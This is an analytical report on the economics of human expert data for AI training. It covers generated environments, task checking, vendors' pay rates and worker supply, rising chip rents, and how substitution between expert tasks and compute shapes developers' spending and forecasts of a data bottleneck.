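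The cheapest generated environments cost 1 to 3 cents each. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports building 3,300 at that cost, with 65.6% accepted on the first attempt. A copy of a website costs about a million times as much, but it is a different product, because each generated environment took about 6,300 output tokens, far too few for a realistic copy of Slack.

Generated environments don't always help. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning in 1,516 of them. The model's training scores kept rising, but its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain.

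Imitating demonstrations from the same kind of environment made two weaker models worse at declining requests. Their scores fell by five to eight points on a test of whether a model declines when none of its tools fits the request. Every request in the demonstrations called for the model to change something, so the models got no practice in declining. Adding requests that the model should decline might fix this, but someone first has to notice that they're missing.

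### Checking that a task is sound

Software catches the simplest faults. In *EnvScaler* (2026), 191 of 266 generated environments passed at least 85% of their automated tests. Most of the faults were ordinary programming errors, and paying a person to look for them would waste money.

Models can also catch graders that are too lenient. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a model reviewed coding tasks that had already passed the usual check against the real fix. The model wrote its own patches and ran them through the grader. It rejected 30.0% of the tasks as too loose and rewrote the instructions for another 16.4%. However, the model itself decided which patches were wrong, so some of the rejected tasks may have been fine.

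A developer can check that a task is possible by building it around a known solution and confirming that the grader accepts that solution. This costs much less than paying a second expert, but it doesn't show that the instructions contain everything needed to solve the task. In contrast, DeepSeek's 2025 filter wrongly discarded tasks that were possible but very hard.

Zeng and colleagues automated part of the blind solve. A model attempts the task with only the request and the files, and lists any missing information. For example, it might find that the files in the supplier task omit a freight charge of 15 cents a carton. Another model adds the charge, and a reviewer checks that the change doesn't give away the answer. Planning the information in advance and repairing tasks this way added 81 Elo points, enough to win about 61% of comparisons.

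In the earlier price example, a blind solver cost $300 a task, so a model that did the job for a few dollars would cut the price noticeably. A second model can find contradictory files or a missing number, but it is less likely to catch the author's misreading of a tax rule if it makes the same mistake.

### Why vendors' sales kept rising

Developers' spending on human data probably grew about 80% in 2026 even though models took over more of the work. 虎嗅网 reports that ByteDance, for example, now pays outside experts $50 to $250 an hour overseas and 100 to 400 yuan (about $15 to $60) in China. The company also set aside more than $10 million for coding data. Meanwhile, investors were reportedly about to value UniPat AI, a Chinese start-up that makes synthetic data and evaluations, at $2.5 billion.

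Sales of expert data can rise even as models replace some of the experts' work. Suppose models do 60% of the work on every task, cutting expert time from ten hours to four, and the price falls in proportion from $2,250 to $900. A developer that used to buy 1,000 tasks would spend more than before if it now bought over 2,500. Changes in expert hours per task of a given difficulty would be better evidence of replacement than sales, but vendors don't publish them.

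Another possibility is that models replace older kinds of expert data while developers order new kinds. Few frontier developers would now pay experts to write school mathematics solutions, but they do buy month-long legal and financial projects. Foody says that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells that knowledge, but it fits the sales figures so far.

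Compute has also become part of the cost of human data. Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. Those salaries probably don't include pay for its expert contractors, which takes about two-thirds of revenue. If Mercor isn't losing money, salaries and running models together take at most the remaining third, and running models takes at most three-quarters of that, or 25% of revenue. The experts would then receive at least about 2.7 times as much as Mercor spends on running models.

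### What this implies for the elasticity of substitution

For simple preference pairs, the elasticity (above 1 for substitutes, below 1 for complements) seems to depend on how much data the developer already has, but the formula used earlier gives the same split between two inputs at every budget. If a human pair costs 127 times as much as a synthetic one and both have equal weight, the formula allocates less than 1% of the budget to human pairs at an elasticity of 2 and 92% at an elasticity of 0.5.

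In Banerjee and colleagues' results, synthetic pairs were a good substitute for human pairs until adding more of them brought little further improvement, and a poor substitute after that. No single value therefore describes how well one replaces the other. With budgets up to $1,000, buying only synthetic pairs was at least as good as buying human ones. With $13,000 to spend on helpfulness, buying only human pairs was best for two of the three models.

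The elasticity is probably low for rubrics. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, extra compute did little to make up for missing human criteria. The elasticity is probably well above 1 for trip planning, web research and some coding tasks, because a program can verify the model's output.

Mechanize claims that data and compute are complements, but this claim is about the compute used for rollouts, not the compute used to make tasks. Even if every task needed exactly 320 rollouts, a developer could use models instead of experts to write the tasks. Experts and compute could therefore be substitutes overall even if tasks and rollouts are complements.

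Developers' spending suggests that generated tasks are not yet a close substitute for expert data as a whole. If an expert's task costs $1,000, a generated one costs $50 and both have equal weight, developers would spend only about 5% of their task budget on experts at an elasticity of 2. The industry is spending billions of dollars on human data, so at that share it would have to spend tens of billions a year on generating tasks, which is hard to fit within its spending on R&D compute. Either the elasticity is lower than 2, or developers give expert tasks much more weight because those tasks teach models things that generated tasks don't.

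## How the supply of expert work grows with money

If a developer that has been buying 500 legal tasks a quarter orders 5,000, the vendor needs more lawyers, or more hours from the lawyers it has, and it may have to pay them more. It also needs reviewers to catch bad tasks and managers to run the project. Vendors found enough people for very fast growth in 2025 and 2026, but they struggled to keep quality up. Each accepted task would therefore probably cost more. Nobody has published a measurement of the increase, but plausible assumptions put it at about two-thirds.

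### People and hours

Most of the five million experts in Mercor's network have probably signed up without doing any paid work. Foody describes them all as "getting paid to train frontier AI models", but at 30,000 people a week, Mercor would pay only about 1.6 million people in a year even if it paid different people every week. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) puts Handshake's network higher, at 30 million users, but that includes users of its job site.

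The experts who take on work spend little time on it. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, an average of 6.4 hours a week across 30,000 people. A vendor can therefore grow a lot by getting more hours from the experts it already has.

Mercor may have done this. Business Insider reported that it was paying contractors $1.5 million a day in October 2025. *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on Mercor's own blog, gives a figure of $2 million a day by May 2026, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives more than $4 million by August. All three put the number of contractors at about 30,000. The last column below assumes average pay of $95 an hour, from a Financial Times profile summarised by Ben's Bites.

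| Month | Paid per day | Paid per person per week | Hours per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.5 million | $350 | 3.7 |
| May 2026 | $2 million | $467 | 4.9 |
| August 2026 | $4 million | $933 | 9.8 |

If these figures are right, the average hours per person more than doubled in ten months. But 30,000 may be a round number that Mercor hasn't updated, in which case some of the growth came from new people.

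At ten paid hours per accepted task, as in the earlier price example, 500 tasks take 5,000 hours. If each expert works 6.4 hours a week for 13 weeks, 500 tasks need 60 people and 5,000 tasks need 600. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so a vendor could probably find 600 for general legal work. Finding 600 would be much harder in a branch of maritime law with 1,000 practitioners, because the vendor would need 60% of them. If everyone worked full-time, 96 people could complete the 5,000 tasks, but few practising lawyers would leave their jobs for a three-month project.

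### Pay by profession

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most workers earn far less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* lists a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, and its *AI Training Coding Jobs* lists a median of $60 for coding. At the bottom, Mercor offered $16 an hour for general work in November 2025, according to Ngo's *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (2025). The highest rate comes from another Bloomberg report, summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*.

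| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up chief executives, venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Radiologists | up to $375 | Ben's Bites |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Coding roles, median | $60 | AITraining.jobs |
| All AI training roles, median | $50 | AITraining.jobs |
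| General work at Mercor | $16 | Ngo |

EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Pay also differs between platforms for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares rates advertised in December 2026. For medicine and nursing, the median was $180 an hour at Handshake and $37 at Invisible. For law, it was $141 at IXO and $20 at RWS TrainAI. Some of the gap is because platforms recruit in different countries, and because "medicine and nursing" covers jobs with very different salaries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

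Advertised rates are an imperfect guide to what experts earn. A vendor may advertise $400 an hour and fill very few places at that rate. Listings can go stale, and one coding role on AITraining.jobs in December had been up for nine months. The site earns commission on some sign-ups, so it benefits when the work looks attractive.

### Whether pay has risen for the same work

There is no consistent series of pay rates from 2023 to 2026, but the available figures suggest a large rise in the average. After the launch of ChatGPT, Surge paid around $30 an hour for work such as rating chatbot answers, according to *Feeding the machine*. Mercor's reported average of $95 is about three times as much, but its experts do more specialised work.

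A change in the mix of work could explain the whole difference. Suppose general work always pays $20 an hour and professional work always pays $120. If 90% of the hours are general, the average is

0.90 × $20 + 0.10 × $120 = $30

If only 25% are general, it is

0.25 × $20 + 0.75 × $120 = $95

The average more than triples without anyone getting a raise. Even if general pay fell to $16, the second average would still be $94.

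In the clearest comparison for similar work, the pay offered fell by 24%. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which paid thousands of people $21 an hour, and offered them places on another called Nova at $16. Two people who received the offer told Business Insider that the work looked similar. This was one vendor and one kind of work, and the number of people who accepted is unknown. But Mercor evidently expected to find enough people at the lower rate, so general workers were probably not scarce.

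For specialists, the direction of prices is less clear. The Information describes a project for OpenAI in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering PhD-level questions, at about two hours a question. An advertisement offering lawyers $400 doesn't show whether the price of such work has changed, because that would require a later rate for the same questions.

The industry's average pay could double while the rate for tax accountants stays the same, so a developer budgeting for a bigger order should ask for quotes in the field it needs experts in.

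### Recruiting people and checking their work

Vendors have automated much of the recruiting. At Mercor, a model interviews each candidate by video for 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times, and Mercor reuses the results for later applications. Interviewing 10,000 people this way takes about 3,300 hours of model time but almost no staff time. An interview can show that someone knows contract law, but it tests their ability to write a fair grader less well.

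Vendors also recruit through one another. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. If a developer splits a large order between two vendors, they might therefore compete for the same people.

Review and management are harder to expand. The founder who told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard also called maintaining quality at scale the "number one bottleneck". A researcher at a smaller lab said it was not easy to find people to oversee the work. Another founder said their company could earn more if it could make more tasks at the quality buyers required.

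A good reviewer of legal tasks needs to know both the law and how models fail. One researcher suggested to Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of AI tools may be a better judge of what models can't yet do than an AI researcher. Few lawyers fit that description, and the best candidates are often the people already writing good tasks. When a vendor promotes them to reviewers, it loses its best task writers just as it needs more tasks.

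Managers at fast-growing vendors are often new to the work too. *Feeding the machine* reports that Handshake's AI business grew from three to 150 people in five months in 2025, after Meta's investment in Scale tripled demand for Handshake's experts overnight. Handshake's chief executive said the company still could not meet demand.

Mercor says it has more than 400 employees, about one for every 75 people working in a given week. Many of those employees are engineers or salespeople, so each project manager probably supervises far more than 75 people.

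Routine administration can also fail as payments grow. Mercor's weekly payments rose from $200,000 to over $14 million. Brazeal and Shimozawa describe project leads who recorded finished tasks in spreadsheets and paid bonuses by hand, so they sometimes forgot a bonus or mistyped the amount. At first, one engineer could run the weekly payout script in minutes, but the payout came to take more than ten engineering hours. Mercor has been automating these steps, which should be easier than automating the judgement of a good reviewer.

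Developers can also use higher pay to improve management. A person familiar with the large Chinese developers told Z Finance that someone earning 100,000 yuan a month (about $15,000) does much better data work than someone earning 30,000. The person also said that few senior people want to lead data work on language models, because papers and new model designs do more for their careers.

### Full-time experts and subcontractors

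Some vendors are hiring experts full-time. Handshake reportedly employs about 800, according to Z Finance. At 40 hours each, they could supply 32,000 hours a week, as much as 5,000 contractors working 6.4 hours each. A vendor with full-time experts trains fewer people, and each gets more practice at writing tasks.

Full-time experts need not cost more per hour. Slashdot's summary mentions full-time positions at Mercor paying up to $200,000 a year, which is about $100 an hour before benefits. But the vendor also pays for idle time. If it has work for someone only 70% of the time, $100 an hour becomes $143 per hour worked. Z Finance reports that Chinese developers' needs can change from month to month, so hiring 50 petroleum engineers full time for one order would be a big risk for a vendor. Full-time jobs make more sense for reviewers, or for fields with steady demand such as software and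 finance.

Chinese vendors often expand through subcontractors instead. In the Beijing order described earlier, the work went to firms in data parks in cities such as Datong and Baoding, then to campus agents, and finally to students. Contractors can expand this chain very quickly by adding agents, but ten times the budget would hire ten times as many students, not experts. Z Finance reports that Chinese developers have hundreds of millions of yuan to spend on data but can't find enough reliable suppliers.

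Developers can also have their own staff label data. According to Z Finance, a research group at a Chinese developer may do this while it waits for chips. The labelling costs nothing extra if the researchers would otherwise be idle, but they are experts in AI, not medicine or law.

### Unstable work

Developers can start and stop orders quickly because workers bear much of the risk. According to 凤凰网, Katya had been saving to rent a flat, but her first project at Mercor ended within days. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening. The training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

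Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired the screenwriter Ruth Fowler for seven projects and dropped her from all seven, according to Longreads. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

Frequent cancellations raise the cost of expert work, because each new person has to learn the project's rules. If that takes five hours paid at $150 an hour, the training costs $750. For someone who works 6.4 hours a week for a quarter, or 83 hours in total, this adds $9 to the cost of each hour. If the project ends after two eight-hour days, it adds $47. Cancellations may also lead people with other options to stop accepting projects, and the best experts usually have the most options. But high pay can keep people despite the uncertainty. One Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again earn as much as they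 did then.

Mercor's data breach in March 2026 also interrupted supply. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company lost its work for Meta because of the breach. The experts were still available, and some, like Fowler, already worked for several platforms, but a developer that leaves a vendor loses a trained team and has to pay another vendor to build a new one. A breach could also put off experts, since Mercor asks some of them to accept a background check and install monitoring software. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, as Mercor's daily payments doubled between May and August.

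### What a tenfold order could cost

Suppose the earlier price example describes an order for 500 tasks. Suppose also that when the developer orders 5,000, pay rises from $150 to $180 an hour to attract more people, the rejection rate rises from 20% to 35% because the authors are newer, and reviewers need two hours per task instead of one.

The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Expert pay per task started | Expert pay per task accepted | Price |
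|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks | $1,200 | $1,500 | $2,250 |
| Pay rises to $180 an hour | $1,440 | $1,800 | $2,700 |
| Rejections rise to 35% | $1,440 | $2,215 | $3,323 |
| Review takes two hours | $1,620 | $2,492 | $3,738 |

Ten times as many tasks cost $18.7 million instead of $1.1 million, nearly 17 times as much, because the price per task rises by 66%. The experts work about 69,000 hours instead of 5,000. At 6.4 hours a week each, the vendor needs about 830 people, rather than the 600 it would need if the hours rose only tenfold.

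Rejections add slightly more to the price than higher pay does. The vendor could therefore save money by reviewing tasks earlier, while authors can still fix them. If a second hour of review kept the rejection rate at 20%, expert pay per accepted task would be $2,025, compared with $2,215 for one hour of review and a 35% rejection rate.

Some costs per task fall as volume grows. A $300,000 copy of a complex product adds $600 to each of 500 tasks but $60 to each of 5,000, if the same copy can support them all. The $540 saving would offset more than a third of the price increase. Models may also take over more of the checking. Handshake is developing an automated grader called Gandalf to rely less on people, according to 虎嗅网.

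The increase would probably be smaller if the developer spread the order over several fields or several years. An order for 500 tasks in each of ten professions needs only about 60 people per profession, although the vendor has to find reviewers for all ten. At the 80% yearly growth estimated for 2026, the industry would take about four years to increase its spending tenfold, which would give vendors time to train reviewers and managers.

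### Adding experts and adding chips

A developer can usually add experts faster than large amounts of new computing capacity. Mercor doubled its daily payments in about three months, whereas a large data centre commonly takes more than a year to build. Smaller amounts of computing capacity can be quicker to add than experts, because a developer can rent existing chips at short notice if it pays a premium, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

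Rented chips are also useful at once, while new experts need training and their first tasks are more likely to fail review. Some work can't go faster at any price. If a legal project takes one person a month, hiring 100 more lawyers produces more projects but doesn't finish the first one sooner. So Greenblatt's argument that labs would struggle to increase spending on environments quickly without waste is still reasonable. Mercor's payments show that hours can grow fast, but not how many of the resulting tasks were any good.

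A developer that expects a new data centre in a year has time to build up a team of experts first. It shouldn't buy all the tasks that early, because some may become too easy for its models before the chips arrive.

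## Comparing cost trends for expert work and compute

A developer planning several years ahead needs to know whether experts or chips will become relatively more expensive. "The price of compute" can mean at least four things, two of which have been falling, at very different speeds, while the other two have recently risen. Hardly any price series exist for human data, so part of the comparison has to rest on assumptions.

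### Four prices of compute

| Price | Recent change |
|---|---|
| Buying a chip, per unit of performance | down about 33% a year, 2023–2025 |
| Renting an H100 chip for an hour, one-year contract | up 38%, October 2025 to March 2026 |
| A million output tokens from a leading model | $15 in August 2025, $40 in late 2026 |
| Reaching a fixed benchmark score | down about 13-fold a year |

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. This rose about 49% a year after inflation, so the same performance cost about a third less each year. The true growth rate is probably between 36% and 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run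 trend, a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

Chips are only part of the cost of computing. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and much of the rest goes on buildings and electricity. But computation per watt has improved about as fast as computation per dollar, so the cost of buildings and electricity per operation has probably been falling too.

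The third price, for tokens, depends on the model's size and the profit the seller wants, as well as on chips. It is also a poor measure of the cost of completing a task, because some models need far fewer tokens than others. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The cost fell only threefold while token use fell almost ninefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much.

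The fourth price reflects both changes. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 47% a quarter on average, which leaves about 8% of the starting price after a year (0.53⁴). The fall is fastest when a score is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

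Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the fall was 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, so the estimate depends heavily on the test used.

One reader of Roodman and Bye reasonably asked how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Another pointed out that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. That objection applies to training tasks, where checking is a large part of the expense.

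When a developer divides a training budget, the relevant price of compute is what it pays per chip operation, which depends on the first two rows. Reinforcement learning uses the developer's newest model, so the developer can't save money by switching to a small model that matches last year's scores. The price of reaching a fixed score matters for work that a cheaper model can do instead of a person, such as applying a rubric.

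### Chip rents rose in 2026

An H100 does as much work in an hour as it did when Nvidia released it in 2022, so its rental price shows what the market charges for a fixed amount of computing. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

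Most of the market had expected rents to fall because Blackwell chips, which do the same work for less, were arriving. Instead, coding agents, open models and video generation used up the spare capacity. Memory prices also soared, making servers so expensive that some operators delayed new data centres. SemiAnalysis sells its rental data and helps AI labs find chips, so it benefits from a shortage, but other sources also show rents rising.

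By mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate that week was $3.53. IntuitionLabs found that between August and October, the price of an H100 rose 15% in Amazon's prepaid blocks and 21% at the cloud company Runpod.

Rents for newer chips also rose. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that short-term rents for the Blackwell B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026. Rents rose 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that renters expect part of the increase to be temporary.

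Listings can exaggerate the trend. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But two of the four chips in that group, the B300 and the RTX 5090, came out after October 2024, so the two medians cover different chips. Over the same period, the median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

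A developer can pay higher rents and still get cheaper computing if it upgrades its chips. At purchase prices, Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100. If rents were proportional to purchase prices and then all rose 38%, a developer that moved from H100s to GB300s would pay 1.38 ÷ 2.33, or 59%, of its old cost per operation, while one that had to renew its H100 contract would pay 138%. The real saving is probably smaller, since B200 rents rose faster than those of older chips.

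### Three prices of human data

The simplest measure of the price of human data is hourly pay. Average pay has risen mostly because the work has become more specialised, and pay for the same work shows no clear trend, as the previous section explained. Zhu and Kang write that the cost of human labour "has been consistently increasing", but they give no series of pay rates. Flat pay for the same work is a reasonable starting assumption.

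The cost of an accepted task also depends on how many hours experts spend on it and how many tasks fail the checks. The usual range of $200 to $2,000 is from early 2026, and there is no comparable range for an earlier year.

The price that matters most to a frontier developer is the cost of a task that its newest model can still learn from. This cost can rise even if the other two prices stay flat. For example, Beam went from reliably solving 10% of its competitive-programming problems to 70%. If each problem had cost $1,000, the cost per problem that Beam couldn't yet reliably solve would have risen from $1,111 to $3,333, with no change in pay. Some of those problems may have been too hard to learn from at first, so the cost per useful problem probably rose by less.

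The developer can order harder tasks to replace the ones its model has mastered. But Epoch AI notes that the tasks models have only recently become able to solve often need more steps, so they take both the author and the blind solver longer.

The earlier price example, which had eight expert hours per task started, at $150 an hour, and one task in five rejected, can show how much this adds. Suppose working through the solution takes two hours, the author spends another three on the scenario and the rubric, and a reviewer spends one hour regardless of the task's length.

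| Time to work through the solution | Expert hours per task started | Price per accepted task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | $2,250 |
| 4 hours | 12 | $3,375 |
| 8 hours | 20 | $5,625 |

Doubling the length of the solution raises the price by only 50%, because the scenario, rubric and review take as long as before. If harder tasks also needed longer rubrics or more review, the price would rise further. But experts who use models to draft documents may need less time.

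A more expensive task isn't necessarily worse value. The eight-hour task costs 2.5 times as much as the two-hour one, so if the model learns 2.5 times as much from it, the price of human data per unit of learning hasn't changed. Old tasks can also become useful for free if a new model sometimes solves tasks that the previous model never solved.

Measured writing times are scarce. The few given earlier range from seconds for an Atari comparison to hours for a rubric. Because they are for different products, they show that buyers moved to slower kinds of work, but not that the same kind of work got slower. To test whether it did, a vendor could record how many hours its experts need to produce an accepted legal task that the newest model solves 5% of the time, then repeat the measurement for each new model. Vendors already track hours and pass rates, but they haven't published such a series.

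### Combining the two trends

In the production function from earlier, with human data at price p, compute at price q and an elasticity of substitution s, the ratio of human-data spending to compute spending changes in proportion to

(p/q)^(1 − s)

For example, if compute gets 30% cheaper and the price of human data stays flat, p/q rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. With s = 0.5, the ratio of spending rises by a factor of 1.43^0.5, or about 20%. With s = 1 it doesn't change, and with s = 2 it falls by 30%. When the inputs are complements, the developer gains little from cheaper compute unless it also buys tasks, so the share of spending on tasks grows. When they are substitutes, the developer buys so much more compute that the share spent on tasks shrinks.

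The next table repeats the calculation with the figures above. A 50% rise in task prices stands for solutions that take twice as long.

| Change in prices | Change in p/q | Spending ratio, s = 0.5 | Spending ratio, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 33% cheaper per unit of performance, tasks flat | × 1.49 | +22% | −33% |
| Chips 33% cheaper, tasks 50% dearer | × 2.24 | +49% | −55% |
| Rents up 38%, tasks flat | × 0.72 | −15% | +38% |
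| Rents up 38%, tasks 50% dearer | × 1.09 | +4% | −8% |
| Fixed-score price down 13-fold, tasks flat | × 13 | +261% | −92% |

The first and third rows lead to opposite conclusions about the same industry. In 2026, a developer replacing its chips with newer ones was closer to the first row, and one that had to renew old contracts was closer to the third. The last row shows how badly using the wrong price can distort the comparison. It applies to choosing between people and a model for a job the model already does well enough, such as sorting comments, not to choosing between writing new tasks and running more rollouts on old ones.

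### Why spending alone can't reveal the elasticity

Human-data spending was about 13% of spending on R&D compute in 2025 and 9% in 2026, using the middle of the ranges estimated earlier. The ratio therefore fell by about 31%. If prices were the only reason, we could work out s from the formula:

0.69 = (change in p/q)^(1 − s)

The answer depends entirely on which price of compute goes into it.

| Assumed change in prices | Implied s |
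|---|---|
| Chips 33% cheaper, tasks flat | 1.9 |
| Chips 33% cheaper, tasks 50% dearer | 1.5 |
| Rents up 38%, tasks flat | below zero, which is impossible |
| Rents up 61%, tasks flat | 0.2 |

(The 61% rise is from the $1.70 contract price in October 2025 to the $2.74 index a year later. The two come from different surveys, so the true rise may be smaller or larger.)

The same fall in the ratio can thus suggest that human data and compute are strong substitutes, that they are strong complements, or that no possible value of s fits. Prices were almost certainly not the only reason for the fall. With s = 1, a drop in the weight on human data (a) from 11.4% to 8.1% would explain all of it without any change in prices.

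The cost of expert work relative to compute could easily have dropped. Harder tasks take experts longer to write, but they also take the model longer to attempt. Epoch AI discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. If a task costs 50% more to write but each rollout uses three times as many tokens, the ratio of human cost to compute cost halves. Developers have also been using more compute to generate and check tasks, which raises compute spending and may reduce what they buy from vendors.

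Better evidence would come from a price change unrelated to how useful either input was. The memory shortage is a partial example. Memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, so higher memory prices make compute more expensive without making it better for training. But demand for coding agents raised compute rental prices at the same time, and the success of those agents may also have made developers want more coding tasks.

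A cleaner comparison would be between a developer that had to renew most of its chip contracts in March 2026 and one that had fixed its rents until 2028. If the first then spent a larger share of its training budget on experts than the second, that would suggest that expert work and compute are substitutes, while a smaller share would suggest that they are complements. Outsiders can't make this comparison because developers don't publish their human-data budgets.

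### The forecast of a human-data bottleneck

Zhu and Kang warn of a human-data bottleneck on the assumption that human data's share of costs will keep rising. So far the share has fallen, and price changes would take a long time to reverse that. If spending on human data starts at 9% of R&D compute spending, with s = 0.5, chips improving 49% a year and task prices flat, human data would take about 12 years to cost as much as compute. If task prices also rose 50% a year, it would take six years.

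An input can become a bottleneck without costing much, though. Suppose developers now divide their money in the best way, that compute triples each year, and that vendors can't supply any more useful tasks than they do today. The formula then gives the following growth in output, compared with now:

| Years from now | Compute | Output, s = 0.5 | Output, s = 1 | Output, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
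| 1 | × 3 | × 2.6 | × 2.7 | × 2.8 |
| 2 | × 9 | × 5.5 | × 7.5 | × 8.1 |
| 3 | × 27 | × 8.7 | × 20.7 | × 23.6 |

The lack of new tasks hardly matters in the first year, but by the third year it has eliminated most of the benefit of the developer's new chips if the inputs are complements. With s = 0.5, no amount of compute could raise output more than about 12-fold.

But the supply of tasks isn't fixed. If it grew 80% a year, as spending did in 2026, output with s = 0.5 would be 21 times today's after three years, about the same as in the s = 1 column, which assumes no growth in tasks. So Zhu and Kang's forecast could come true if the elasticity is low and vendors run out of people who can write hard enough tasks, but rising costs alone wouldn't be enough. Vendors' growth in 2026 is evidence against the forecast for now, although hours and sales don't measure how many of the tasks still taught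 the newest models anything.

### The forecast that human data will become cheap

The opposing forecast is based on the falling price of machine work. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI model able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The AI would become cheaper than a person who charges $2,000 after about 1.4 years, or after two years if prices fall only fivefold a year.

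This is a good argument about any one kind of data, such as solutions to school mathematics problems. But a frontier developer mostly wants data on work that its best model can't yet do reliably, and no model can supply that work at any price. By the time models can produce the data cheaply, the developer's own model has usually learned the skill. The price of the previous year's data can therefore collapse every year while the developer's total spending on data keeps growing.

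Cheaper machine work also can't save much on tasks that models already generate. A generated coding task costs perhaps $50, by the earlier estimate, compared with about $1,000 for one written by an expert. A 13-fold fall in the cost of generated tasks would bring that $50 below $4, saving the developer about $46 more per task. Developers that still buy expert tasks must do so because those tasks are better, so generated tasks have to improve before many more buyers will switch.

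Epoch AI also gives reasons why the price of machine work may fall more slowly. A model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent. Small models that imitate large ones are more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the measured fall in price may be overstated. Both problems would matter when models write training tasks, because a brittle model's mistakes end up in the grader.

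Spending on human data could also shrink if the data becomes less valuable to the buyer. A reader of Zhu and Kang suggested that rivals will train on the outputs of the model trained on the expensive data, which would eliminate the buyer's advantage. If a rival can copy most of a new skill within months, a developer will pay less for the tasks that teach it, however many hours they took to write. Companies make this copying harder when they forbid it or hide their models' reasoning, which protects the value of both the data and the model.

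The fall in data spending that OpenAI once projected now looks implausible, though spending could still fall later. It would most likely fall first in coding, where programs can check generated tasks. Law and medicine would probably follow, since models still miss many of the requirements in experts' rubrics.

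## Counting human data in measurements of AI progress

Studies of AI progress usually divide it between two causes, more compute and better algorithms. They have no separate category for human data, so its contribution is counted as better algorithms. The resulting error is probably small in the best-known historical study, which covers only pretraining. It could be much larger in estimates based on the benchmark scores of finished models, but nobody has the records to measure it.

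### Effective compute

Researchers compare improvements by converting them into compute. If a new training method reaches the same score with half the compute, its gain is 2. Effective compute is the compute a developer used, multiplied by all such gains.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted each model's error in predicting standard texts to a formula of this form:

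error = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−ht)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and t is the time in years. Improvement from a larger N or D counts as scaling. The rates g and h measure how fast the error fell at a fixed N and D, which counts as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithms contributed a gain of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

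D measures only the amount of training text, so gains from better text are counted as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Expert data would hardly change D, because a few thousand worked answers add little to trillions of tokens.

### How purchased data becomes an algorithmic gain

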